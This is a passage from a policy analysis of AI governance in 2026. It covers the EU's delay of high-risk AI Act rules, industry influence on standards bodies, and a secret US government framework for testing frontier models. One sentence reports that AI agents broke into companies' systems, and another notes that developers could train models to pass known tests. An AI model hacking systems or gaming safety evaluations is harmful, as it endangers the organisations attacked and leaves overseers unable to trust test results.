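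The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and the European bodies drafting them had indeed missed their deadlines. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden of digital regulation on European firms. More than 120 civil society organisations objected that its wider package of changes would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

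In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 and the rules for regulated products until 2 August 2028. The delay does not cover the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. In August 2026 the EU AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties, including through fines, so it can now demand information that the British and American institutes have to ask for.

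The companies' letter is clear evidence that industry wanted the delay and acted to get it, which satisfies part of Carpenter and Moss's test. It is harder to show that the letter caused the delay, or that the delay was against the public interest, since the standards were late. Industry's role in making them late deserves more attention than the letter. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the members of the main standards committee represented companies or consultancies. The committee may have been slow only because the work was difficult. But regulated companies have little reason to hurry when they write the standards and late standards postpone the rules.

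The delay was public and elected legislators debated it, so it is an announced revision of the timetable. If the Commission asks for another delay in 2027 for the same reason, the date will start to look like a policy kept for show.

### Secret tests of American models

The American government took on more power over AI developers in 2026 than it admitted. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the government's actions amounted to licensing in practice, as the title of Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) suggests. The article reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced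 models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. It did not publish the document, say how it would measure the models, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests cover hacking, a pressing concern for the government because AI agents had broken into companies' systems only weeks earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

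The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued several federal agencies for information, amid allegations that the framework could be hiding corruption and the manipulation of AI (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages of records, but the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what was in the framework. In November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

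Some of this can reasonably be kept secret, because developers who knew the exact tests could train their models to pass them, and a list of the weaknesses a model had found would help attackers. But these reasons do not justify hiding who makes the decision, what kind of result would block a release, or whether every company faces the same tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, and the same warning applies to the government's tests of AI.

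The government stopped a leading developer from selling its best models, which does not look like capture by industry. But the available facts don't rule out another kind of drift, in which officials use a safety test to reward companies they like and punish those they don't. Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon only months before the Commerce Department acted. The two events may have been unrelated, but an outsider can't check without seeing the standard the department applied.

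Secrecy also prevents outsiders from answering the first of the four questions, whether the people who decide can say what failure would look like. If a model passes and then helps someone attack a hospital, nobody outside the government will know whether the test was too easy, whether officials ignored the result, or whether they had ever agreed on a limit. A government can publish its standard and still protect confidential details, as it does in aviation, where anyone can read the rules an aircraft must meet but Boeing's designs remain private.
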